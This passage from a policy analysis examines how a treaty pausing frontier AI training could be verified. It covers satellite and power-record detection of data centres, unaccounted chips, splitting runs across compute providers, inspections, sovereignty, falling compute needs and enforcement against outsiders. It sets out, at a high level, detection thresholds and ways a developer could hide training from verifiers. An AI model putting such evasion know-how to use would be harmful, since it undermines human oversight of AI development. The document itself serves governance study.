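Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch had identified which data centres house the chips for only about 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large sites.

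Satellites can find many of the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks too large for the building. The cooling units at a site with 1,000 H100s resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling outside. Power records are also ambiguous, because factories and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads too.

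Detection may fail below about 10 megawatts. That figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, which found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four below. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

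This is a serious problem for the draft agreement, which covers clusters 625 times smaller than the 10-megawatt site. For those, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections. The draft lets inspectors demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each such inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft also provides for each country to gather its own intelligence, but this can't replace inspecting a site.

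Hidden capacity matters less in a short pause on frontier runs. At the speed in the draft's timetable, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks, roughly a third of SB 1047's threshold. A developer would take a large risk for a fairly small gain. Under an agreement lasting years, the same cluster could complete a frontier run.

### Runs split among providers

A developer might also use known chips but divide a run so that no compute provider sees the whole. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank transaction to avoid a reporting rule. The developer might train the parts one after another under different accounts, or train them at the same time and share results between them. A developer could also disguise training as another kind of workload.

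This paper for AAAI, an AI research conference, concludes that detection is probably feasible and practical. Providers would need to estimate how much computing each job used, record its network traffic and know who the customer was. They would report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which could look for parts of the same larger job. The paper assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, so the exchange would be manageable.

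Providers already collect many of these records but share them only to a limited extent, according to the paper. Countries would have to agree on a reporting system, or providers would have to volunteer the records. The method also assumes that the provider is honest and independent of the developer. A company that trains in its own data centre keeps its own records, and a government that wanted to hide a run could tell a domestic provider to falsify them.

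Running the parts at the same time in different places is still technically difficult. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that needed about 500 times less communication than standard training, but the models had at most a billion parameters and ran on four servers with eight GPUs each. Nobody knew whether the approach would work for a frontier model. If it does, slow connections between groups of chips will also become a weaker safeguard.

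Their test of success suits permanent regulation better than a pause. They assume a developer wants its model within 18 months, and count detection as effective if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more. A verifier of a six-week pause would need an alert within days. The pause should also cover the model wherever it is trained, because if it covers only a named cluster, the developer can copy the checkpoint to another provider and continue there.

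### Secrecy, sovereignty and cost

The draft would let inspectors from a rival power examine a company's training code and data. Scher and colleagues propose supervising and logging this access and forbidding inspectors to remove data from the site. They say military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but admit that other countries might find this unfair. Baker and colleagues hope that mutually trusted equipment can analyse the data and reveal only whether the operator has complied. Until such equipment exists, anyone worried about secrets has a good reason to prefer switching the chips off, because an inspector can confirm that they are off without reading any code.

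Smaller countries have the strongest grounds to object over sovereignty. The United States and China could amend the agreement for every member, while the others could only make recommendations. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its covered chips. The paper cites nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for intrusive inspections, but acknowledges that its conditions for leaving go beyond those readily found in earlier treaties.

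A related fear is that governments would misuse the power to track chips and researchers. The paper counters that superintelligence built by a private company could concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This argument is much stronger for readers who expect superintelligence soon. The paper also suggests narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency, which would be sensible whether or not superintelligence is near.

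The authors accept that the agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, give up useful advances and end the American lead. They would limit the harm by letting companies keep running existing models, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the harm that remains. Readers who put the chance far lower may reasonably reject a halt lasting decades. They could still support a six-week pause over a specific danger, since it would do much less harm.

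The draft treaty also leaves a gap by letting existing models run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive checks. METR's findings on how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's work suggest that this point may be close.

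### Falling compute needs and countries that stay out

Better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if an unregistered cluster of 16 chips needed two years to train a model at the start, it could train a model of the same ability in 27 days three years later. The technical body could lower the FLOP limits quickly, but each reduction would extend the treaty's restrictions to more clusters that are harder to find.

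The draft treaty would therefore ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Its authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the ban is enforceable because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, whom governments could interview and whose employment they could monitor. But a few people with ordinary computers might make progress on a new approach, and the authors acknowledge that small projects would be harder to detect. A short pause has little need for such a ban, because at the same rate of improvement, compute needs would fall by only about 12% in six weeks.

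Countries outside the agreement could keep training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. This could work for some time, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

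If a country went ahead anyway, the draft allows sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. The authors cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, but acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The threat of force is least believable against a country with nuclear weapons, because a strike could start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. If the authors' estimates are right, developers planning a six-week standstill would not need such threats, since even the closest outsider would need months to catch up.
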